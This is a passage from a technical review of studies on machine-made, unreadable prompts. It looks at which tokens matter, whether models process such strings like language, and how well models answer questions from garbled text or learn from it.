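Two groups of researchers have studied what individual tokens contribute to machine-made prompts. In December 2024, Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted, replaced and shuffled the tokens of prompts for six open models. In May 2025, Melamed and colleagues measured each token's influence across a wider range of models.

The prompts in the 2024 study meet an easier requirement than the closest evil twins, because each only has to reproduce a single continuation. The researchers had a model continue passages from Wikipedia, always choosing the most probable next token. They then used a version of GCG to search for ten tokens that made the model write exactly the same continuation. They left out passages whose continuation resembled the real article, since the model might have memorized it, and discarded searches that found no exact match.

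For Pythia-6.9B, the model the paper covers in most detail, this left 208 cases. The original passages averaged 39 tokens and the continuations about eight. The sample contains only prompts that worked, and it is small because the search takes so long on a large model.

### Tokens that can be deleted

To find out which tokens a prompt needs, the researchers removed each one in turn and checked whether the model still wrote the same continuation. If a shorter version worked, they started again from that version, stopping when every further deletion changed the output. Tokens removed this way are called prunable.

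One string that contained "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics" and ended with a quotation mark made Pythia-6.9B write "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The procedure could delete "proper", "SP", "184" and other tokens, but not "pulls", "Ryan", "critics" or the quotation mark. The original passage introduced a quotation from a named critic at a magazine, so "critics" and the quotation mark are at least loosely related to what they replaced.

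On this model, 73.2% of the prompts could lose at least one token, and those prompts lost an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. The average across all 208 prompts was 1.9 tokens, or about a fifth. Rakotonirina and colleagues attribute the surplus to the search, which has to fill a fixed number of positions even when fewer would do. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-linguistic tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens and 24.1% of those kept, which fits this explanation. The researchers also found that prompts longer than ten tokens only contained more useless tokens.

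They describe prunable tokens as ignored by the model, which is slightly more than the test shows. If "autoimmune" and "antibodies" both point to the same topic, a prompt might still produce the same output after losing either word, but not both. The procedure would then delete one of them, even though the model had been using it. A deletion can also make the continuation much less probable without changing it, as long as each of its tokens is still the most probable one at its position.

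The share of tokens that can be pruned varies considerably between models. The averages in the last column cover all prompts, including those that could not be shortened.

| Model | Prompts | Could be shortened (%) | Tokens removed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73 | 1.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86 | 2.9 |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60 | 1.2 |
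| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27 | 0.4 |

OLMo-7B-Instruct is the only instruction-tuned model here, and almost no tokens could be removed from its prompts. Its continuations were about as long as the other models', so length doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps it was harder to make this model continue a Wikipedia sentence, so the search used every position. The evidence is limited to one such model and 104 prompts, but the figure of one fifth may not apply to the chat models that jailbreak suffixes target.

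### The last token

The procedure almost never deleted the last token of a prompt, and replacing it almost always ruined the output. This token often leads naturally into the continuation. For example, one prompt ended in "coincide", and the model continued "with the Garden State Parkway". Another ended in "technical", and the continuation began with "skills".

Rakotonirina and colleagues checked this impression against the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the machine-made prompts never occur there, but pairs made of a prompt's last token and the first token of its continuation were about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

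This happens because the model computes its first new token at the position of the prompt's last token, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that first new token. In Tarasov and colleagues' experiments with vectors, nearly all the errors that made the rest of a text go wrong were in its first two tokens. A search that needs an exact match therefore has to get the opening right, and ending the prompt with an ordinary word that usually comes before that opening does this efficiently.

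The last token in these prompts clearly has something like its ordinary role, but that role is narrow. The word "coincide" makes "with" likely in any text, and it can't be what directs the model to a road in New Jersey.

### Fillers and key tokens

After pruning, the researchers replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile, one at a time. They counted a substitute as equivalent if the continuation stayed exactly the same. They found at least one equivalent for 76.4% of the tokens. The average number of equivalents was 302.8 and the median only 15, because a minority of tokens had a very large number.

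The prompts are still fragile. On average, only 302.8 of 10,000 replacements left the output unchanged, so about 97% changed it. Cherepanova and Zou's prompts had seemed fragile too, but the number of substitutes that preserve the output shows how tokens differ, which a count of failures does not.

A filler is a token that cannot be deleted but can be replaced by many unrelated tokens. The most frequent substitutes were word fragments, numbers and common surnames such as "Smith" and "Brown". Rakotonirina and colleagues suspect that some of these positions need a number or a name, but not a particular one. If they are right, a filler can still give the model information, such as that a date or a person belongs in that position.

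A key token has few substitutes, and they tend to be related to it in meaning. In one prompt "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and in another "Iran" could replace "Tehran". Other matches were looser, such as "then" for "before" or "meeting" for "forming". The researchers confirmed the tendency with FastText, a program that scores how similar words are by the contexts they appear in. Substitutes in small sets were on average more alike in meaning than those in large sets.

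No sharp line separates fillers from key tokens. In its examples, the paper marks tokens that have more than 50 substitutes, but the counts run from zero into the thousands, and ordinary-looking words fall on both sides of that cutoff. Of the language-like tokens, 34% had more than 50 substitutes, compared with 55% of the non-linguistic ones.

The key tokens are evidence against treating the whole string as a password, since a password containing "Ireland" would stop working if that word were changed to "Irish". Swapping related words is a small change to the input because the model gives them similar embeddings, having learned that they appear in similar contexts. Those contexts are much of the information the model has about the words' meaning, so the similar embeddings explain how the substitution works without showing that meaning is irrelevant to it.

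The researchers also tested whether people can tell which tokens matter. The paper's four authors, who could see the full prompt and the continuation, marked 1,971 tokens as important or not. The tokens they marked important had a median of 2 substitutes. For the others, the paper's text gives a median of 15, but an appendix table gives 35.

On a sample of 50 tokens, all four raters agreed 63.3% of the time and at least three agreed 89.8% of the time, well above the 12.5% and 62.5% expected if each had tossed a coin. But anyone who has read a continuation about the Greek Orthodox Church is likely to mark "Greece" as important. The result shows that important tokens tend to have a visible connection to the continuation for people who have already read it. Testing whether people could predict the continuation from the string would require outsiders who had not seen it or helped to design the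 study.

### When a changed word changes the output to match

Some replacements altered the continuation only slightly, and in a few of these cases the change made sense. One string contained "feather 517 chant collectively", and the model continued it with ", as if they were a single bird." Replacing "feather" with "bands" made the continuation end in "band". Replacing "Several" with "Accordingly" earlier in the string had no effect.

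Another prompt contained "Phoenix" and produced "making it the largest city in Arizona". Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the last word to "Canada". This is a better example than the bird, because the model can't have copied "Canada" from the prompt. It had to use what it had learned about Toronto in training. Both statements are also true. Here the string meets the standard of correspondence.

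To see how common this was, Rakotonirina and colleagues collected the cases where a replacement changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3% of the total. They then used FastText to test whether the original and replacement tokens were each closer in meaning to the new word or the old one. The original token was closer to the new word in 48% of cases, and the replacement token in 59%.

The two percentages should be about equal if the changes had nothing to do with meaning, and near 0% and 100% if every change matched perfectly. The 11-point gap is therefore evidence of some correspondence, but not much. The measure may understate it, because many replacements involve word fragments or common words with no clear relation to either version, and these would pull both figures towards 50%. But the sample leaves out all the replacements that wrecked the continuation, so it can't show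 how often a change has an orderly effect.

The order of the tokens before the last one matters, although the researchers had expected those tokens to behave like a loose list of keywords. They shuffled the prompts and measured the result with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. The average score was 0.03 when they shuffled every token and only 0.06 when they left the last token in place.

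That is not yet evidence of grammar, because shuffling tokens also splits words into pieces. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked at pairs of neighbouring tokens that also occur side by side in the Pile, in either order. In 60.5% of these pairs, the prompt used the order that is more common in the Pile, compared with 50% expected if the search had no preference. Short sequences in the prompts follow natural order somewhat more often than chance, but the prompts as a whole have no recognizable sentence structure.

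### Punctuation, nouns and rare words

Melamed and colleagues studied more models, though smaller ones. They applied the matching search from their work on evil twins to 17 open models with at most 3 billion parameters, and to their own small model trained on children's stories, whose tokens are whole words. They kept only prompts whose divergence from the original was 10 or less. For the story model, 2,043 of 5,000 prompts met this limit.

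Their influence score for a token is the KL divergence between the full prompt and the same prompt without that token:

sᵢ = KL(p ‖ p₋ᵢ)

Here p is the prompt and p₋ᵢ is the prompt with token i removed. A score near 0 means removing the token hardly changes the model's replies. This measure is finer than pruning because it registers changes in probability even when the most likely reply stays the same. The table gives the three highest scores for two readable prompts and their machine-made versions. The first pair comes from the story model and the second from Pythia-1.4B.

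| Prompt | Most influential tokens |
|---|---|
| "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." | full stop 14.80, "Tom" 7.65, "played" 2.13 |
| Machine-made version, ending "waved glanced dancers." | full stop 16.23, "Bee" 2.75, "dancers" 0.74 |
| "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." | full stop 4.00, "Construct" 2.04, "book" 1.74 |
| Machine-made version, containing "books" and "URL" | "?)." 3.68, "URL" 2.65, ":**" 0.77 |

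In most machine-made prompts, one token had far more influence than the rest. In the models without chat training, that token was most often a punctuation mark, while nouns were most common among the less influential tokens. Natural prompts followed a similar pattern.

Punctuation marks scored high because they usually came at the end of the prompt. Removing the full stop from the sentence about Tom leaves it unfinished, so the model will probably continue it, and replies that begin a new sentence become very unlikely. The high score therefore doesn't mean that a full stop carries more content than "Tom". Melamed and colleagues also attribute the effect to the special role of the final token.

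The last token of a prompt may matter less in chat models, because fixed markers normally separate it from the first token of the reply. That would fit the finding that punctuation dominated the top rank only in models without chat training. The markers are also a reason to be cautious about applying the results on last tokens to jailbreak suffixes.

"URL" is more informative because it means the same as "web address" but shares no sequence of letters with it. It was also the second most influential token in its string. Like the foreign words in the earlier twins, it seems to be there for its ordinary meaning.

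For the two models whose training data the researchers could examine, most tokens in machine-made prompts were rarer than those in natural ones. Token frequencies were also more even in the machine-made prompts. Normalized entropy measures this evenness by dividing the entropy of the token frequencies by the highest value possible for that number of different tokens. Four words used equally often score 1. If one of them makes up 85% of a text and the others 5% each, the score is 0.42. For the story model, natural prompts scored 0.71 and machine-made prompts 0.90. For Pythia, the scores were 0.80 and 0.93.

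Machine-made prompts may contain rare tokens because those tokens are undertrained, as Melamed and colleagues suspect. Undertraining also produces glitch tokens. But there are less interesting possible reasons. Most entries in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that can pick any entry will produce rare tokens even if it doesn't favour them. Comparing the prompts with random strings would show whether the search picks rare tokens more often than chance.

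The pruning results suggest another reason. On Pythia-6.9B, the tokens most typical of those that survived pruning were content words such as "British", "King" and "inaugural", while function words such as "was" and "for" were typical of those removed. A prompt with only ten tokens and no grammar will use few function words. Because these are the most common words in English, that alone will make the prompt's tokens rarer on average.

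### Whether these prompts work through ordinary language processing

Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that machine-made prompts work because of how models process language in general. Their main evidence is that natural prompts respond similarly to the same treatment. When they pruned the original Wikipedia passages, they could shorten more than 99.5% of them without changing the continuation, removing 61% of the tokens on average.

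Pruning removed at least one of the last ten tokens, those closest to the continuation, from 95% of the passages, even though the passages were long. For example, the model still continued "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third" with "of which would come from the Treasury" after "the Government for" was deleted. Many pruned passages were no longer grammatical. The last token was even more important than in the machine-made prompts, and the remaining tokens again included fillers and key tokens.

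Deleting words from a readable text can therefore produce something close to gibberish that still works, without any search for strange tokens. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) found that pruning ordinary prompts made of worked examples could even improve performance. On several tasks, the pruned prompts often did better than those from RLPrompt, which searches directly for effective token strings.

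Some of these similarities are stronger evidence than others. Any system that predicts text from left to right is likely to depend heavily on the last token, whatever it does with the others. Prunable tokens are also unsurprising in both kinds of prompt, since people write redundantly and the search has to fill its positions. Key tokens with related substitutes are better evidence, because they suggest that a word like "Ireland" affects the model in much the same way in a jumble as in a sentence.

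The activations, however, suggest that models process machine-made prompts differently from natural language. In 2023, Kervadec and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 study, concluded that models have developed "a distinct pathway to process unnatural language", partly because the two kinds of prompt had little overlap in the units they activated. Melamed and colleagues' classifiers also distinguished between the two.

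To choose the activations for the classifiers, Melamed and colleagues took each layer's output at the last token and calculated how much each unit differed, on average, between the two kinds of prompt:

Δⱼ = (mean of unit j over natural prompts) − (mean of unit j over machine-made prompts)

A simple classifier then used only the units with the largest differences, and only at the last position. It may therefore have learned just which tokens the prompts end with, since natural prompts mostly end in a full stop, while machine-made ones may end in "?)." or "!". But that explanation is hard to reconcile with the results for random strings, which also seldom end in a full stop, yet similar classifiers could barely separate them from natural prompts. This makes the classifiers' success difficult to interpret.

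In the more useful test, Melamed and colleagues set the same units to zero, which harmed both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers. The harm, judged by the model's ten most likely next tokens, was greater than when they disabled randomly chosen units. In some models, the first and last layers had a stronger effect.

The equal harm suggests that the model also needs these units to process natural prompts, which just produce different values in them. This isn't conclusive, because units with large differences may also have large activations, and setting those to zero could disrupt any input. Choosing the random units to have activations of similar size would control for this.

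Different words activate different units even in ordinary text, so prompts that activate different units can still share processing. In Kervadec and colleagues' larger model, the more similar two human prompts were as input, the more units they both activated, with a correlation of 0.65. The correlation was 0.89 for pairs of machine-made token prompts but 0.24 for a human prompt paired with a machine-made one, so input similarity explains much less of the overlap between the two kinds.

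The same paper also contains an early hint of the pruning results. The models' attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others, was concentrated on slightly fewer tokens in machine-made prompts. Kervadec and colleagues suggested that the search might have put meaningful information into only some of its five positions.

On balance, the evidence suggests that these strings carry limited usable meaning. Models seem to respond to some of the words through associations learned from ordinary text, and the last token in particular often works as it would in ordinary text. The strings make little use of grammar, and many of their tokens have no effect that depends on their meaning. The results on tokens and activations come from models released between 2022 and 2024, with at most 12 billion parameters. The only instruction-trained model in the 2024 study already differed from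 the others, because fewer tokens could be removed from its prompts without changing the result.

Pruned natural prompts could help settle the disagreement about activations. They look almost as broken as machine-made prompts, but their words come from a sentence a person wrote. If they activated the same units as machine-made prompts, the supposed separate pathway would probably be a response to missing grammar. The case for a separate pathway would be stronger if they instead activated the same units as complete sentences.

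## Unreadable strings that models can translate, answer questions from and learn from

Researchers found jailbreak suffixes, LM Babel and evil twins by searching for strings that make a model give certain replies. Duan and colleagues, who made the garbled GoldMine sentence, searched instead for strings that a model could turn back into a given piece of English. They then asked several models questions about the strings and trained other models on them. Their title echoes the argument that attacks on image classifiers exploit real features of the data, and they make a similar claim about text.

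### A search for strings that can be translated back

For an English text S, the search looks for the string S′ that makes S most probable as a translation:

S′ = argmaxₓ Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

Here x is a candidate string, t is an instruction such as "Translate the above sentences into natural languages", and P_M(S | x, t) is the probability that model M writes exactly S when given both. The sum covers two chat models from 2023, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna 7B, so the search tends to select strings that both can translate. Suppose one string gives the sentence a probability of 0.5 on Mistral and 0.02 on Vicuna. The logarithms add up to −4.61. A string that gives the sentence a probability of 0.2 on both models scores −3.22 and would rank higher.

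The search uses the same kind of token swap as GCG:

1. Shuffle the words of S and insert several exclamation marks at random places.
2. Split the string into one model's tokens and use the gradient to shortlist replacements for every position.
3. Make a batch of candidates, each with one randomly chosen replacement, and convert them back into ordinary text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the other model, pool the candidates and calculate the score of each on both models.
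5. Keep the best candidate and return to step 2.

The conversion back into text is necessary because the two models divide text into tokens differently.

As in GCG, the objective does not measure readability, but it favors keeping the words the search started with, because the word "stock" is usually the strongest evidence that the original sentence contained "stock".

When the researchers asked for translations, the result matched the original text word for word for 56% of the strings made from short invented facts and 66% of those made from arithmetic problems. Many of the other translations were close. An automated judge rated 86% of the translated facts as implying the original, but only 65% of the translated arithmetic problems. The 65% is odd because an exact copy always implies its original, so the figure should be at least 66%.

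This is the same objective that Cherepanova and Zou used for LM Babel, except for the request to translate, so a string could pass this test by acting as a password that triggers the target text without carrying its meaning.

### Answering questions from the strings

Duan and colleagues made two sets of questions. For the first, SynContextQA, GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 short statements about invented companies and people, so a model could not know the facts from its training. The researchers picked 100 statements that differed from one another as much as possible. One was "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", and the questions were which company launched it and what EcoGardens launched. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected keywords.

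The other set, SimGSM8K, contains 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems. In both sets, the search garbled the background text and left the question in plain English. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Shuffled" is the search's starting point.

| Model | Facts, plain | Facts, shuffled | Facts, garbled | Arithmetic, plain | Arithmetic, shuffled | Arithmetic, garbled |
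|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (search) | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Vicuna 7B (search) | 96 | 40 | 86 | 63 | 12 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| Average of the five unseen models | 98 | 54 | 80 | 88 | 27 | 54 |

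On arithmetic, the five models not used in the search kept 62% of their plain-text accuracy, compared with 42% for Mistral and Vicuna, the two that were used. If the strings exploited accidents in those two models, they should have worked best on them. The strings seem to be usable because of something that models have in common, which is good evidence against the by-product view for strings of this kind.

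In the paper's summary figures, unseen models recover 82% of their normal accuracy on facts and 62% on arithmetic, but these figures include what the models could already do with shuffled words. The search closed about 60% of the gap between the shuffled and plain-text scores on facts, and about 45% on arithmetic.

Comparing the two kinds of test also suggests that models translate these strings partly because the search selected strings that trigger translation. If Mistral could write out 66% of the arithmetic problems exactly and solve 85% of problems in plain English, it should solve about 56% by translating first, but it solved 42%. For Vicuna the same calculation gives 42%, and it solved 20%. A model that can write out a problem on request apparently can't always use it to find the answer, though the comparison is rough because Duan and colleagues don't name the model that did the translating.

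The advantage over shuffled words also depends on how the researchers presented the text. In a test reported in an appendix, they put the garbled text in one message, had the model reply "OK, got it", and asked the question in the next message. With this format, Llama 3 8B's score for shuffled facts rose from 29% to 51%. On arithmetic, its advantage from the search shrank from 32 points to 9, and the average advantage on the five unseen models fell from 27 points to 18. With only 100 problems, each score has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the average gap is fairly reliable but the figures for single models are not.

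Chat training is evidently not necessary for coping with garbled text. To test whether models learn this from messy requests in chat training, the researchers gave base models, which have only learned to predict text, a few solved problems in plain English before each garbled one. With eight solved problems, Mistral 7B got 38% of the garbled problems right and 71% of the plain ones, while Llama 3 8B got 42% and 87%. Chen and colleagues found the same with a newer model, OLMo-3.1-32B. When given shuffled working for competition problems, the base version answered 78.3% correctly and the instruction-trained version 77.7%.

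### How much the original words explain

NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), a feature article from the university where several of the researchers work, describes the strings as having "no recognizable words". The printed examples contradict this. One arithmetic problem begins "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms". Its garbled version contains "algebra dinner", "WriteStatus" and other unrelated fragments, but also all twelve distinct words and numbers in that opening.

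Words like these are enough to answer many of the questions about invented facts. The question "Which company launched a new sustainable packaging initiative?" includes the whole fact except the company's name, which appears in full in the string about EcoGardens. To answer, a model only has to find something in the string that looks like a company name.

Arithmetic is a harder test, but a solver could still guess correctly. Suppose the question asks how many arms Carly's animals have in total. A solver who sees the words in no useful order might assume a group of starfish with the same number of arms, plus one seastar with a different number. The numbers 7, 5 and 14 can fill those three roles in six ways, but these give only three totals (49, 77 and 103) because multiplication doesn't depend on order. A guess would be right a third of the time, or half the time if the solver knew that starfish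 usually have five arms.

Duan and colleagues did test keywords alone, keeping the 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens in the original problem that an automated measure ranked as most influential, in their original order. Given 70% of the tokens, four models solved 12% to 25% of the problems, compared with 41% to 75% when given the garbled strings. Mixing random tokens in with the keywords made little difference.

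The control removed information that the strings keep, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that the strings contain more than keywords. In the one example the paper prints, the 70% version of the starfish problem is missing the number 14, so nobody could solve it. If each number has a 70% chance of surviving, all three numbers in a problem like this one survive only 34% of the time. Missing numbers would explain why Llama 3 70B did worse with these keywords (24%) than with shuffled words (38%), even though the keywords were in the right order.

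The shuffled baseline is fairer because it keeps every word. The search beat it by 26 points on facts and 27 on arithmetic, so it must have added something useful. It may put words back into a helpful order. In the GoldMine string, 21 of the 28 pairs of surviving words are in their original order, compared with 14 expected by chance. But in the starfish string, leaving out words that occur twice in either version, only 14 of 36 pairs are, slightly fewer than the 18 expected by chance. Three or four printed examples can't settle this, but anyone with the full set of strings could check it in a few minutes.

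The search also adds clues that were not in the starting text. The string for "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative" contains "um nouvelles packstoff", which combines Portuguese for "a", French for "new" and a German term for packaging material. Melamed and colleagues' evil twins also contain translations, so in both cases the content goes slightly beyond leftover English.

A third possibility is that the baseline is too low. A jumble full of exclamation marks may lead a chat model to reply that the text makes no sense, even when it could have found the answer. Llama 3 8B's score for shuffled facts rose 22 points just from moving the question to a separate message, which suggests that presentation explains part of the difference.

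The most useful test would compare how well models do with each garbled string and with only its readable words, kept in the same order. Duan and colleagues made similar stripped versions to illustrate how models process the strings, but don't report a score for them. If models did equally well with the stripped versions, the removed text would be just noise, whereas a worse result would mean that some of it carried information.

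Duan and colleagues also tried starting the search without the original words and excluding them from the candidates, and found that performance was "significantly sub-optimal". The paper gives no figures for this experiment, although it comes closest to testing whether a model can get content from a string with no readable words. The question-answering results show that models can use ordinary words despite a great deal of noise, but they are not good evidence of a vocabulary that only models can read.

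### Training models on garbled instructions

In another experiment, Duan and colleagues used LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written instructions and answers for turning a base model into an assistant. The instructions were too long for the search, so GPT-4 shortened them. The researchers then garbled the short versions, left the answers in plain English, and trained Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 70B on these pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on the short plain instructions, on random tokens and on empty instructions.

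GPT-4o compared the models' answers to ordinary requests in AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers. A win rate of 50% would mean that training on garbled instructions worked as well as training on plain ones. The rates were 49.78%, 47.13% and 52.22%, which average to the 49.71% in Duan and colleagues' abstract. The body of the paper also gives an unexplained average of 48.82%. Models trained on random or empty instructions did much worse.

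The models also took MixEval, which combines questions from many existing tests. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Training instructions | Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | Llama 3 8B, free answers | Gemma 2 9B, multiple choice | Gemma 2 9B, free answers | Llama 3 70B, multiple choice | Llama 3 70B, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54.5 | 58.3 | 60.7 | 61.6 | 72.1 | 80.9 |
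| Garbled | 55.2 | 55.4 | 62.3 | 60.3 | 70.7 | 79.9 |
| Random | 56.3 | 44.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Empty | 57.9 | 46.7 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 61.1 | 66.2 |

For Llama 3 8B, empty instructions gave the best multiple-choice average and plain instructions the worst, so that part of the test can't show whether the model learned anything from its instructions. In the free answers, which are more informative, garbled instructions beat empty ones by 8.7 points on Llama 3 8B and 13.7 on Llama 3 70B, but by only 1.1 on Gemma.

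*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that models trained on answers alone, with empty instructions, still follow instructions, although this training directly teaches only what good answers look like and not how they relate to requests. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also trained models on answers alone, and attributes the result to an ability to process instructions that they had already acquired in pre-training. A model that follows plain requests after training on garbled ones therefore may not have learned anything from the garbled text. The evidence that it did is the difference in performance between models trained with garbled instructions and models trained with empty ones.

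Surviving keywords could explain that gap. A garbled request for a bread recipe probably still contains "bread", so the model trains on an answer that fits its prompt. Random tokens have no connection with the answer, and training on them might even lead a model to ignore its prompt. Training on shuffled or keyword-only instructions would show whether the search adds anything, but Duan and colleagues didn't include either in this experiment.

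The nearest substitute is *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), in which Alajrami, Tan and Aletras damaged about 123,000 instructions in milder ways, such as shuffling, deleting or replacing a quarter of the words. They trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 72 billion parameters. When every instruction was damaged, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 58.4% on GSM8K. With clean instructions it scored 65.8% and 58.4%. Before this training it had scored 65.8% and 56.3%. Since even clean instructions barely changed the scores, the similar results are weak evidence that the model understood the damaged ones.

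Duan and colleagues also tested whether training on garbled text makes a model better at reading it. They garbled 1,333 training problems and 654 test problems from GSM8K, paired each training problem with several worked solutions, and trained four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. On the garbled test problems, models trained on garbled problems averaged 31.8% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for those trained on plain problems, 14.5% for those trained on empty problems and 11.9% for those trained on random tokens.

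The strings must therefore share patterns that a model can learn from one problem and apply to another. The model might only need to learn which kinds of token to skip, or that numbers matter more than the code around them. Again, training on shuffled problems with random tokens mixed in would show how much of the gain comes from learning to handle noise in general.

The same experiment shows how much choosing easy problems raised the earlier score. Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 50% of the 100 selected problems in garbled form, but only 21.4% of the 654 less strictly selected ones, even after training on plain versions of similar problems. Training on garbled problems did not match training on plain ones. Duan and colleagues think this is because longer texts are too complex for their search.

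### Filtering noise and reordering words

Duan and colleagues propose that a model gets an answer out of such a string by ignoring the irrelevant tokens and then inferring how the remaining words belong together. Their evidence comes from token importance, the similarity of activations and the words that a model's middle layers seem to predict.

They measured importance by deleting one token at a time:

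I(xᵢ) = ‖ h(x) − h(x without xᵢ) ‖

Here h is the list of numbers that the model's last layer computes at the final position, and the vertical bars stand for the distance between two such lists. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, tokens from the original problem mostly had high importance, and most of the others had low importance. This supports the filtering idea and agrees with the pruning experiments, in which models performed almost as well after researchers deleted some tokens. It also fits the keyword explanation, because deleting tokens that weren't in the original problem should have mattered more if they had carried much of the content.

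To look for reordering, Duan and colleagues compared the activations for a garbled text with those for its plain version. The activations became more alike as the model processed the question that followed, especially at words related to the text. The researchers conclude that the question helps the model organize the keywords, and that a garbled string may not have the same effect in an unrelated context.

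The growing similarity has a simpler explanation. These models process text from left to right, so adding a question can't change the activations already computed for the string before it. The increase has to come from the activations for the question itself, and the question is the same in both inputs. Identical words tend to have similar activations even after quite different texts. Following an unrelated text with the same question would show how much of the similarity is due to this, but the paper reports no such control and shows only three examples.

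The researchers also converted activations from the model's middle layers into words, using the part of the model that normally chooses the next token. For a text about Brandon, who sold geckos, the keywords in the string were "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He", and the converted words included "brandon He sold" and "sold twice". For "Ruiz receives a monthly salary of $500", the converted words included "Ruiz a receives a receives a salary". Some pairs of words are in a more natural order than in the string. But a model that has just read "Brandon" in any text about selling will probably predict "sold", so the pairs may reflect ordinary next-word prediction rather than a reconstructed sentence.

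In an appendix, the researchers try to extract grammar using a simple program trained on normal sentences to estimate, from a model's activations, which words depend on which. For the EcoGardens string, the program produced a diagram, part of which they read as "EcoGardens proceeded initiative that launched one sustainable pack." This reading has the right words, but the initiative does the launching instead of the company. One hand-picked part of one diagram is not much evidence that the model recovered the structure.

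*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence from scrambled sentences, at least when no question follows. It measured whether pairs of models treat the same sentences as similar. The agreement score was 0.47 when both models read intact sentences, 0.44 when one read paraphrases, and 0.22 when one read the sentences with their words scrambled, about the same as for plain word lists (0.21).

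In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched intact ones better than paraphrases did, since they contain the same words. In later layers, paraphrases moved closer to the intact sentences, and scrambled sentences fell further behind the paraphrases. If models routinely put jumbled words back in order, the scrambled sentences should have caught up. Duan and colleagues suggest that a question may prompt models to reorder the words, but in that case the reordering depends on readable English.

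### Earlier experiments with scrambled text

Other researchers had already drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from models' correct answers to jumbled text. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made 100 versions of each pair, shuffling both sentences so that no word stayed in its original place, and counted how often the models still gave the right label.

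RoBERTa correctly labelled 90.6% of the intact sentence pairs in one test set. When it had labelled an intact pair correctly, it gave the same label to an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions. Random guessing among the three labels would give 33%, and a model that ignored word order altogether would score 100%. This average is more informative than the share of pairs for which RoBERTa labelled at least one shuffled version correctly, which was 98.7%, because random guessing would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts.

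Sinha and colleagues took this as a sign that the models did not know syntax the way people do. On standard theories of meaning, a thoroughly scrambled sentence doesn't state anything, so nothing can follow from it, and a model that confidently gives a label must be relying on the words alone. Two human experts labelled 200 scrambled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. The researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so its perfect score on them is not a fair comparison.

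The two papers disagree mainly about what a correct answer from scrambled text shows. Sinha and colleagues treat it as a failure to detect that the text is no longer a sentence, while Duan and colleagues treat it as success in recovering the sentence. The better reading depends on whether the question can be answered without the sentence's structure. Many inference pairs and most of the invented facts don't require that structure. Some arithmetic problems do, and the models lost much more of their accuracy on those.

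Sinha and colleagues also found that a model can learn to treat scrambled text differently from intact text. They trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled sentences. The share of pairs with at least one accepted shuffled version fell from about 98% to 33%, with no loss of accuracy on intact sentences. The original model therefore accepted shuffled sentences because its training did little to discourage this, not because it couldn't detect the shuffling.

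Models can put scrambled letters back in order more easily than scrambled words. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, kept the words in place and scrambled the letters inside them, so that "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". This changes the tokens almost completely, but GPT-4 still reduced the number of wrong characters by 95% when restoring the sentences. The researchers used news from March to August 2023 because models were unlikely to have memorized it.

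They also asked multiple-choice questions about the scrambled news and measured the result in a way that would have helped with the GoldMine strings:

Relative gain = (scrambled − replaced) / (intact − replaced)

Each term is the percentage of correct answers, and "replaced" means that random letters took the place of the original ones. Subtracting the "replaced" score removes the answers a model could get without reading the text. GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the accuracy gained from the intact text. On mathematical word problems, where the numbers stayed readable, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

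Scrambled text looks like gibberish but clearly carries usable meaning, because each word keeps all its letters and most sets of letters in English fit only one word. Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, studied a milder scrambling that leaves the first and last letters in place, and found that few words become indistinguishable. Those that do, such as "form" and "from", usually occur in such different contexts that a model can easily tell them apart. A string made by search may not keep the original letters, because the search can overwrite a word entirely.

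### Results on newer models

Duan and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated their experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have run related tests on newer models, but with scrambled text instead of strings found by a search.

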